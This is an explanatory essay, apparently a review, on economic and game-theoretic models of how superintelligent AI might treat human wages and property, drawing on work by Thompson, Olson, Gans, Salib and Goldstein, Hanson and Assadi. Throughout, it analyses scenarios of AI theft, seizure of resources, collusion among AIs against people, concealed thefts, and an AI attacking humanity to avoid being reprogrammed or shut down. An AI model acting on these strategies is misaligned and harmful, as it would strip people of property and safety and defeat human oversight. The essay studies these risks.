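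Charles Dillon responded that comparative advantage shows who should do which task but doesn't determine what anyone earns. Every worker has a comparative advantage in something, yet about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet. He argues that if AI labour becomes cheap enough, the market wage could fall close to zero, and people would have to live on other income. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while most of them lost their jobs and wages collapsed.

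Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, published in May 2026, is more optimistic. It compares people to a weaver's apprentice who winds thread onto bobbins all day. The master could do this faster, but only the master can weave at the pace the merchant wants. The essay describes a similar division of work in hospitals, where AI can read chest X-rays better than radiologists, while radiologists talk to patients and decide on treatment. It assumes AI will have better uses for its computing power than these conversations.

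Krier also predicted a period of about 10 to 20 years in which people and AI systems do better together than AI does alone. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2025) describes a similar period in chess. After the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted matches in which players worked with computers. For a time, these teams beat computers playing alone, but today it isn't clear that the human adds anything.

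People can keep a comparative advantage long after teams of humans and AI stop doing better than AI alone. An investor hires a secretary to free up his own time, even if he doesn't need the secretary's advice on deals. But once people are useful only for freeing up AI time, their pay depends on how much that time costs.

### Wages when AI labour can be copied

If employers can run another copy of an AI whenever they need one, the cost of doing so limits wages. In the earlier example, an hour of the baker's work replaces a twentieth of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour costs $200, no employer will pay her more than $10 an hour. If that cost falls to $40, her wage can't exceed $2 an hour.

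Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* develops this into a general model. He measures each kind of work by the computing power an AI would need to do it. In the simplest case, once AI does some of every kind of work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her in the most demanding work she can do. The baker replaces 0.05 AI-hours, and an AI-hour yields 1,000 units of research, so she earns 50 units.

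That is twice what she earned when bread cost 5 units a loaf. If AIs bake some of the bread themselves, a loaf sells for 10 units, which is what it costs them to make, and the baker gets the whole gain from trade. But the AIs then save nothing by buying from her, and would lose nothing if she stopped selling.

Restrepo explains why AI would take over at least part of all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that growth cannot do without, even though Ricardo's law might seem to leave some of it entirely to people. Computing power can keep growing while the number of workers stays roughly the same. If only people produced energy, for instance, a shortage of energy would soon hold back everything else. People may keep other work to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but the same limit applies to their wages, because employers would use AI if people asked for more than it cost.

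Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero in this model because Q grows and H does not. *We Won't be Missed* puts the computing power of one brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. By those figures, eight billion brains still have at least 8,000 times as much computing power as all those computers. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54, which would make the human contribution negligible.

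Labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Restrepo finds that total wages after AGI are eventually at least as high as before. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in a competitive economy they would stay outside the zone only if they produced at least as much outside it. But this assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it must outbid AI companies for them, and the guarantee fails for the same reason that the baker can't afford her upkeep.

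Restrepo thinks AGI would help by increasing the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it did not, he finds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That helps workers who own some of those resources, but someone who owns only her labour could still lose.

Responding in *Discussion*, the economists Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are more doubtful about wages. They point out that today's workers can learn little from comparing full automation with none, because work is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The economists also worry that AI companies' owners could gain enough political power to change how income is divided, so that workers might not receive even what their work is worth.

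Wages also depend on the path to full automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing power limits automation, total wages rise steadily, although workers in some occupations lose income for a time. If AI's abilities limit it, wages can jump. People who can do the last task that AI has not mastered earn a high premium until AI masters it. Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh reach a similar result in their model. As Smith summarises it, machines make human work more valuable until they take over the last task, and then wages fall suddenly and steeply, though not to zero. In Korinek and Suh's model, scarce land and energy could also push wages down in the long run, while faster innovation could push them up.

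How far the limit on wages falls depends largely on how cheap computing becomes. Econlib reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It argues that such falls cannot continue for long, because the transistors in today's chips are only about 140 times larger than the smallest possible ones. But that ratio compares widths, so it greatly understates the space saved by shrinking transistors in two dimensions, and it leaves out better software. Neil Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. More efficient hardware contributed a further 45-fold increase.

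Hardware progress has slowed. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018. A study of jobs that computer vision could already do found that people would remain cheaper than automation in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Expensive AI could therefore keep wages up for a long time. A superintelligence that could design better chips and build its own factories would probably shorten that time.

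### Work that people want people to do

Some customers care who does the work. Chess is more popular than it was before computers beat the best human players, because people enjoy watching other people play. Susskind groups such preferences into three kinds. First, people may value a painting because a human painted it, or a race because humans are testing their limits. Second, they may want someone who can feel their distress, for example when they are dying. Third, they may believe that a human morally ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal.

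Restrepo expects that enough computing power would overcome most of these preferences. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child a far better AI diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Neil Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of computing power could replace an athlete, since human effort is much of what the audience pays to see. Where they are right, the cost of an AI does not limit wages, and people could earn far more than the cost of the computing power needed to copy their movements. Susskind thinks few preferences are that firm. Patients who prefer a human doctor today may change their minds as AI doctors improve, and future audiences might even prefer music made by a machine.

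These jobs also depend on who has money. A superintelligence that lacks human values would not pay extra for a human singer, so nearly all the demand would have to come from people. Suppose a singer and a barber have $100 between them, and each is the other's only customer. If together they must buy $20 of food and electricity each week from companies run by AI, their money will run out after five weeks, however much they value each other's work. To keep working, they need customers with other sources of income, such as landowners, shareholders or people who receive payments from the state.

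## Whether a superintelligence that could steal would rather trade

People can live off their land or shares only while nobody takes them. Thompson uses four cases to work out when the paperclip machine would steal people's zinc instead of buying it. In the first, people can punish theft. In the second, they can't punish it, but they can move to the territory of a rival AI. In the third, they can do neither, and a single AI rules them indefinitely. In the fourth, the AI has only one chance to take anything.

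### When people can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it buys, and worst if people punish it. People do best when it buys.

Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with the people's decision. They will punish a theft only if punishing it costs them less than the theft. He ranks the payoffs without giving figures, but suppose the zinc is worth $50 million to its owners, and recovering it and punishing the AI would cost $30 million. The AI foresees that the owners will act, so it buys the zinc. If acting would cost $80 million, the owners will let the theft stand, so the AI steals the zinc.

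The law therefore protects people only from thefts that are worth punishing. Thompson accepts this and notes that societies already tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But a machine could exploit this tolerance by taking many small amounts. People might then do better to punish a small theft at a loss to deter the next one, but the game has only one round and so leaves this out. The game also assumes that people see what the AI has done, while a superintelligence might hide a theft or make it look like a fair sale.

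The same reasoning applies to fraud, blackmail and pollution. Thompson suggests that economising may be an instrumental goal, like staying in operation or acquiring resources, because using no more resources than necessary helps an agent pursue any final goal. If so, people can influence the machine through penalties even if they don't understand its final goal.

### When people can move to another AI

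Now suppose the AI can evade or undo any punishment. Several equally strong AIs each control their own area, and none can take from the others. Each year the local AI can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim", taking some but leaving enough that people don't want to go. People see what it does, then stay, attempt a punishment that achieves nothing, or move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. In Thompson's model, they stay as long as the AI only skims, and leave permanently if it ever takes everything.

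The AI never buys, because it gets more by stealing a share of what people have. If it is patient, it does this every year, because stealing everything would reduce its later income. If it is impatient, it takes everything at once and people leave. People who stay and lose a share each year are worse off than they would be under an effective law, but much better off than if they lost everything.

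How much the AI can take from people depends on how hard it is for them to leave. Suppose a rival would take 20% of their output, and moving would cost them the equivalent of another 20% a year. The local AI can then take almost 40% before anyone gains by leaving. This limit also requires a rival that takes less than the local AI. Thompson suggests a rival might do so because it needs little zinc, is more benevolent or is better at stealing.

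The idea comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout's paper on local government. Economists had worried that people would understate how much they valued a public service, hoping others would pay for it. Tiebout answered, according to CSISS's *Charles M. Tiebout*, that people who can choose between communities show what they want by "voting with their feet". The ability to leave could also discipline greedy officials, whom *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) compares to firms that lose their place in a competitive market by charging too much. New communities can also form to attract residents whom the existing ones serve badly.

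Tiebout called his model "extreme". According to *Tiebout Model*, it assumes that residents can move freely, know what every community taxes and spends, have many communities to choose from and aren't tied to a job. A family moving between American suburbs may come fairly close to these conditions, and it keeps its savings and legal rights when it moves. People fleeing an AI that had just taken everything would have little to bring with them. They could take their skills but not a mine or a farm, so being able to leave protects skills better than land.

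A suburb also wants new residents because they pay taxes, whereas a rival AI would want refugees only if what they produced for it was worth more than the resources needed to keep them. Thompson recognises that the AIs might collude, which leads to his third case.

### When one AI rules everyone

In the third case, people have no useful move. The AI chooses each year whether to buy, steal or tax, and once again it never buys. Taxing is still a kind of theft, because people get nothing in return, but it leaves them enough to have a reason to keep producing.

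Suppose miners produce zinc worth 100 a year as long as the AI takes no more than 40. If it takes all 100, they see little point in mining for it and produce only 10 a year from then on, which it also takes. Let S be the gain from taking everything once (100), T the yearly gain from taxing (40) and s what is left to take in each later year (10). The AI's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth

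T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

and stealing everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

The numerator is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing, and the denominator is how far its income falls after the first year if it steals. With these figures the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values stealing at 110 and taxing at 80, so it steals. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values stealing at 190 and taxing at 400, so it taxes. The same formula gives the threshold between skimming and stealing when there are rivals, with T as the yearly gain from skimming and s as what remains after people have left.

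Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But to be patient, it must also expect to stay in control. If it cares equally about every year but sees a 40% chance each year of losing its position to a rival or a newer system, it should value next year's tax at only 60% of this year's, which is below the threshold, so it steals.

Fast growth has a similar effect. In the two-good economy that illustrated von Neumann's model, machines and energy doubled every period. An AI that could invest zinc at that rate would prefer one unit now to anything less than two next year, so it would behave as if its discount factor were 0.5, even if it cared only about the number of paperclips in the distant future. With the figures above, it would tax only if its investments grew by 50% a year or less.

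Thompson also warns AI designers about building AIs that care only about the near future. Some researchers have proposed such systems because they may be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down, but in his model these are the systems that take everything. His warning matters only if a short-sighted AI becomes too strong to punish, which the design is meant to make less likely.

### Warlords and settled bandits

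The model of a ruler who taxes out of self-interest comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, so his victims have little reason to produce anything he could steal. Olson argued that a bandit can get more by settling in one place, keeping other bandits out and taking a regular share. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him, despite heavy taxes, to roving bandits such as White Wolf.

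Olson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, because he receives a share of its output. A ruler who gets 40% of any extra output will build a road if each dollar spent on it adds at least $2.50 to output. His subjects are better off than they would be among roving bandits, but he will keep raising taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that he collected less.

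The historical example is weak. Yu, Chen and Lai (2017), in *The Demand and Supply of Protection*, point out that Feng fought White Wolf in 1914, several years before he became a warlord, and that he rarely held territory for long. By Olson's reasoning, a ruler who expects to leave soon should behave like a roving bandit. The paper also cites a model by Moselle and Polak in which a state that emerges from banditry can lower people's output and welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), objects that Olson treats the settled bandit much like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

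Cowen's objection has less force against the paperclip machine, which really would calculate what served its goal best. But Feng needed people to farm the land and serve as soldiers, and the machine might not. Yu and colleagues describe a warlord's troops as a liability as well as an asset, since he would soon lose his power base if he didn't look after them. A superintelligence with its own robots would have no followers to look after.

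Thompson adds that a patient AI might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people might then invest more and produce more for it to tax. Olson was sceptical of such promises, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to hold him to them. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property. People who expect a ruler to break his promise won't make the extra investment, so he gains little by making it.

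### If the AI can run the mines itself

Thompson's result depends on the assumption that an AI that took everything would then have less income than it could get by taxing. This is reasonable for a warlord whose peasants would stop planting, but it may not hold for a machine that can do the work itself.

Suppose we extend Thompson's model so that the AI can seize the mines and run them with its own machines, earning 60 a year after all costs. It then gets 100 at once and 60 in every later year, compared with 40 a year from taxing. The formula gives a threshold of 60/40, or 1.5, which no discount factor can reach. The table shows what each option is worth to the AI.

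| Discount factor | Tax 40 a year | Take everything, then 10 a year | Seize the mines, then 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 640 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 6,040 |

Patience protects people in the third column's case, but in the fourth's it makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI also values the larger income that the mines will bring later. In general, patience can lead the AI to tax rather than seize only if s is smaller than T, meaning that it would get less each year without people's cooperation than with it.

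An AI might move gradually from taxing people to seizing the mines as its machines improved. If it could earn only 10 a year by running the mines itself, it would tax whenever its discount factor was at least 0.67. At 35 a year the threshold would rise to 0.92, and above 40 it would always seize the mines. An AI that had taxed people for decades could therefore stop and seize the mines without any change in its goal or its patience. People could delay this if they could wreck the mines during a seizure and keep the AI's later income below 40, but a superintelligence would have a strong reason to prevent that.

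Moving to a rival fails for the same reason. An AI that runs the mines itself loses nothing when the miners leave, and a rival that can run its own mines has no use for the miners either.

In a footnote, Thompson explains why he expects human output to stay valuable. Even an AI that is better than people at making zinc, he argues, might leave the job to them because of their comparative advantage, and use its own processing power for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines. The AI would then tax the work people do.

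The footnote identifies a real cost of running the mines. Suppose they would bring in 60 a year but tie up machines that could earn 45 elsewhere. The AI would then gain only 15, and a patient AI would go back to taxing. But removing the miners would also free the land and energy that support them. If those resources could earn 30 a year in another use, seizure would be worth 45 a year, which is again more than the tax. So comparative advantage protects people here only if their work is worth more than the best other use of the land and energy that support them, the same condition that limited their wages. Olson makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers. He writes that they had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them.

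### Paying in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc, so it has no future tax income to protect. People move first and decide whether to produce a large stock of zinc or only enough for themselves. The AI then decides whether to steal from them, trade with them or ignore them.

If people build up a large stock, the AI steals it. If they produce only for themselves, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI has better uses for its time. But it can offer to pay now for zinc that people will produce later. Suppose a completed trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if it values a later gain at least 60% (30/50) as much as an immediate one. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence level.

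Thompson writes that human welfare worsens from one case to the next, but in his own payoffs, people who are paid in advance do as well as people protected by law. In the model, people paid in advance always deliver the zinc they promised, because otherwise the AI would come back and take what little they have. But the payoffs leave out the work they would save by not delivering. If avoiding that work were worth more to them than what the AI could take, they would have a reason to default, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay.

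*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study the caravans that traded ivory and rubber in nineteenth-century Africa, in what is now Angola and the lands to its east. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was often stronger than the villages it visited, because it controlled the supply of guns. Villagers who were robbed also had little chance of catching the caravan on its way back to the coast. Yet by the end of the century, exports from remote producers through Angola were worth close to $4 million a year.

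Leeson's explanation is that villagers kept few goods in store and traded on credit. A caravan paid an elephant hunter in advance for a set number of tusks, then waited months or even years for them. It often paid in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which the villagers soon used up, so the caravan couldn't take the payment back. Credit also gave a caravan a reason to protect its debtors from other caravans, because it would lose the ivory it was owed if they were killed.

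Some villages held their wealth in cattle and slaves, which they could not hide. They demanded tribute before they would trade. Caravans that wanted future deliveries paid it, which helped cover the villagers' losses to caravans that refused and robbed them. A similar arrangement might work with a mix of patient and impatient AIs, as long as the patient ones wanted something that people had yet to produce.

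Credit protected villagers from caravans that wanted ivory, rubber or beeswax, because the villagers still had to gather these goods. It worked poorly against caravans looking for slaves, because the people they wanted were already there to seize. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit before the middle of the century and many afterwards, as these goods replaced slaves in the trade.

Zinc ore, farmland and sunlight resemble the slaves more than the ivory, because they already exist and a superintelligence could take them without anyone's promise to deliver. People can withhold only work they have not yet done, which gives them bargaining power if the superintelligence needs that work and can't force them to do it.

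### Thompson's conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He argues that the AI will not take everything if any one of these conditions fails clearly enough.

If the AI can replace human work, the third condition is unnecessary, because even a patient AI that nobody can punish or escape would take everything if it could earn more each year from the seized property than from its owners. Of the three protections, only punishment can work when the AI doesn't need human output. If people could still switch off its power supply, for example, the AI might lose more than it gained by seizing the mines.

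In his model, an AI that is too strong to punish and deals with people year after year never buys from them, because it gets more by skimming or taxing. An AI trades only when people can punish it or when what it wants doesn't exist yet.

### An AI that can't control its own agents

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) offers a different reason for restraint, which doesn't require the machine to need people. Gans starts from what economists call a jungle economy, where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI stronger than every human, and with a use for every resource, would leave people with nothing. But an AI built to make paperclips doesn't start out that strong. It has to spend resources to gain power, and it will do so as long as each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses.

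Gans then assumes that the AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only by creating one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip machine now faces the same problem people faced when they built it. The new agent would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would keep all the resources for itself and the machine would make no paperclips. A machine that understood this would not create the agent.

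The paperclip machine could still safely create AIs that do research, because they would have no power to take its resources and would have the same reason not to create a power-seeking agent. The machine would then have to get its zinc through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that it could not make people worse off.

Gans considers whether a paperclip-making AI could give its agent the goal of seizing resources and handing them over. The agent would have to stop once it had done enough. But it could never be certain that nobody would need it again, so it might keep gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips. Gans sees no clear reason why an AI would be better than people at solving this problem.

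A superintelligence might well be better at controlling the agents it creates, and it might also manage without separate agents. Gans concedes that his result fails if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goal, and he leaves open whether this is possible. Thompson instead assumes that his AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

The argument also assumes that the new agent would certainly turn on its maker. Suppose the machine could make a million paperclips through trade, or a billion if a loyal agent seized everything for it. If it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it should create the agent whenever the chance of loyalty exceeds one in a thousand. Even if every AI declined to create a power-seeking agent, a person might still build one.

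## Property rights and law

In Thompson's model, an AI too strong to punish pays only for things people have not yet made. Some writers think law could protect people's existing property even from very capable machines, either because the machines would profit from trade or because they would need their own property to be secure.

### Law before values

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) describes a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law was more important. If you had to move to another country, you probably wouldn't consult a survey of what people there believe. You would look for a place where your skills were in demand, goods were cheap and you had little reason to fear robbery or murder. If you were retiring, you would care less about the demand for your skills but just as much about crime.

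Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as capable as possible and to obey the law, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, people will be like retirees, with little to sell, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. He sees only weak reasons to care what else the robots want. For example, newcomers who enjoy the same hiking trails will make the trails more crowded, but newcomers who enjoy the same food will make it easier to find.

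On this view, people could live alongside even the paperclip machine, as long as it bought its raw materials instead of taking them. But Hanson assumes in his post, without explaining why, that the robots would use the same law with people as they use among themselves. Younger people have a reason to respect a retiree's savings, because they expect to live on savings one day too, but a superintelligence might use one law for its own kind and another for people.

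### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict between humans and AIs more likely. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner whose AI has the wrong goals does best to reprogram or replace it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Since police and governments would take the owner's side, it also has a reason to disable humanity as a whole.

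They model this as a game between humans and an AI. Each side can either attack, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone too. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides therefore end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and only their ranking matters.

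Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving it a right not to be deleted while still letting its owner make it work. The AI will accept this arrangement if it gets more than 1,000. The owner must keep more than 3,000. Otherwise he would rather leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. Both conditions can hold when there is 5,000 to divide, but not when there is 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would honour the right for long.

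### Many small contracts

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

Without a court, whichever side receives its goods first does best by keeping them and giving nothing in return. A court that penalises cheating removes this temptation. In the model, each honoured contract gives both sides 3 units. A successful attack on a peaceful opponent still gives the attacker 5,000 units but ends all trade. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001 units, which makes peace the better choice.

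In this calculation, a gain from the last contract counts as much as a gain today. If the AI instead has a discount factor of δ from one contract to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that trades every day meets this condition if it values a gain next year at least about 80% as much as the same gain now, but an AI that trades once a year must value it more than 99.94% as much. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of contracts needed, but if δ is 0.9994 or lower, no number is enough.

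Peace also requires trust. Even if trade is worth more in the long run, an AI that expects humans to attack does best by attacking too. If we treat the decision as a single choice and lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it sees at least an even chance that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak. Humans would then be giving up some of what they could extract from AIs, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

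They cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea, but in neither case could one group have replaced everything the other produced.

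### When people have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing that AIs want. People could sell land and other resources, but each only once. After that, their safety would depend on comparative advantage, which would not protect them from an AI that was short of energy.

The destruction caused by a war could also deter an AI. In one example, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects to get 40% by fighting and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. The stronger the AI is, the less people can keep under such a division. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning, and war destroyed only 1% of resources, it would expect to get about 98% by fighting. It would then prefer peace only if people held less than 2%.

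Salib and Goldstein design their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. This group includes some systems more capable than any person. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way," with or without AI rights, if an AI can win easily and needs nothing from people.

The scheme might also help a moderate AI become too strong to control, because an AI that can own property can buy computing power and weapons. To prevent this, the scheme would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and deny them the right to copy themselves freely. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm. People could also prepare to wreck the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. The legal restrictions work only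 while courts can detect and punish violations, so they help to stop a moderate AI from becoming too strong but do little against one that is already beyond control.

### Property as a convention

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes similar rights but does not assume that AIs want human labour. People could live entirely on rent, interest and dividends. He thinks AIs would leave human property alone because attacking it would make every AI's own property less safe.

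Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't do this partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing all the property in one state would make owners elsewhere fear they were next. People would then work and invest less, so there would be less to buy.

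He compares this to War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was recovering from the First World War and fighting a civil war, so expropriation explains only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner, whereas AIs that took only human property might not alarm other AIs as much.

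The theory behind the Alaska example is that property solves a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by following the rule it expects others to follow. For example, where everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left alone will crash, so each driver keeps right whatever side they prefer. Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point, a rule people settle on because everyone expects everyone else to, and that it does not depend on affection, shared values or equal strength. Nor is it an ancient human instinct. Many hunter-gatherers oblige a successful hunter to share his kill, and they may ridicule, shun or even murder him if he persistently refuses. So a machine could respect property without having human values.

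A hypothetical example shows how much risk it would take to deter AIs from seizing people's property. Suppose ten equal AIs own 90% of all wealth and people own 10%. If the AIs seize people's property and divide it equally, each AI's share rises from 9% to 10%. This is a bad deal for an AI if the seizure creates more than a 10% risk that it will lose everything. If people own only 1%, each AI's share rises from 9.9% to 10%, and a risk above 1% is enough to deter it. In this example, seizure is unprofitable when the risk exceeds the human share of wealth.

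People might be safer as their share of wealth shrinks, because the AIs would gain less by seizing it. But the AIs might see less danger in taking 1% from owners who are very different from themselves. The outcome depends on whether each AI believes the seizures would stop with people.

### Rival conventions

Assadi recognises that AIs might settle on another rule. One possibility is that a single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no other owners to reassure and could take what it wanted. This could happen if an AI that improves its own software soon surpassed everyone else.

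To estimate the chance of a software explosion, Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, for example, doubling the research makes software four times as efficient. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r was above 1 in recent AI research. But that research had growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden acceleration would lack. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 5–10%, a personal estimate based on very noisy data.

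Another possible rule gives property only to AIs that are very good at making agreements. They could divide up human property and trust one another to stop there. Assadi expects two obstacles to remain even for fully rational AIs. The AIs may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or to bind themselves to keep a promise later. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their treaty, but one party might hide a back door in that AI.

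He notes that Amazon is far better at organising people than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet the man is safe from it. A simpler explanation for the man's safety is that both are subject to a government that can punish Amazon. AIs also would not need to solve all their coordination problems to exclude people. They would only need to agree on one rule, that AIs may own things and humans may not, and believe that the others would follow it.

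The remaining alternative is a system in which only AIs hold property. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and he sees no reason why future conflicts should set all AIs against all humans. Some people and some AIs might side together against others. He thinks that denying AIs rights could create that division, since slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. After Haiti's revolution, for example, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. AIs that own property under the same law as people would have less reason to see humans as the enemy.

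Assadi's argument therefore works best if AI develops slowly, many kinds of AI share power, and AIs still have to predict one another's conduct from past behaviour. AIs could then join human companies and markets while they still had something to gain from people, and they would inherit human property law when they no longer had anything to gain.

### Could AIs draw a line that excludes people?

Filan questions whether AIs would see themselves in the position of their human victims the way he can easily imagine being an Alaskan. An AI that does useful work might not fear the fate of people who produce nothing, and AIs could adopt a rule that only productive owners keep their property.

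Assadi told Filan that a rule letting others seize the property of anyone who has stopped being useful would threaten AIs too. In an economy with weak, medium and strong AIs, the weak ones have work today, but better models will eventually replace them. They will then be in the same position as the humans, with savings but nothing to sell. An AI that expects to become obsolete should therefore oppose the rule.

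This reply makes the argument depend on continuing progress and on AIs that can't easily keep up with it. Filan suggests that engineers might design AIs to be upgraded repeatedly, which would be much harder with human brains. An AI that expected regular upgrades would have less to fear. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded as well, perhaps as digital copies of human minds. He also speculates that changing fashions could make some AIs obsolete even after scientists had nothing left to discover.

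Assadi and Filan then consider a harder case, in which the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and know that nobody will ever replace them, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and people do none. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if the strongest ones robbed people. Filan answers that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Assadi points out that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own data centre. Both agree that nobody knows how hard it will be to protect computers from such sabotage.

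Even if the weaker AIs can resist, they will do so only if they believe the strongest AIs would turn on them next. The strongest AIs could try to reassure them, for example by giving them a share of what people owned. People would be safest if AIs could not make such reassurances believable, but it is hard to predict whether systems better at planning and persuasion than any human could do so.

The abolition of slavery shows that societies can end one kind of property and keep the rest. Assadi mentioned to Filan that people once owned slaves and now own only other things. Slave owners lost what the law had treated as their property, but other owners generally kept theirs. Seizing human savings would not be a moral advance, as abolition was, but the precedent still counts against the idea that any large exception to property rights destroys them all.

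### What earlier conquests show

Assadi argues that much stronger groups have seldom taken everything from weaker ones. Britain did not confiscate all property in India, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors also left the people they conquered with some property. But like the warlord Feng, these conquerors generally needed their subjects' work and taxes, so the cases are weak evidence that a superintelligence would let idle owners keep their property.

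The removal of the Cherokee is a harder case for Assadi because they had treaties with the United States. According to Assadi, President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Native Americans to farm more efficiently, expecting that they would then need far less land and that the United States could take most of the rest without harming them. Andrew Jackson's government instead stripped the Cherokee and other nations of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He doubts that the policy served American interests, since other Native nations then trusted American offers less and the later wars grew more costly.

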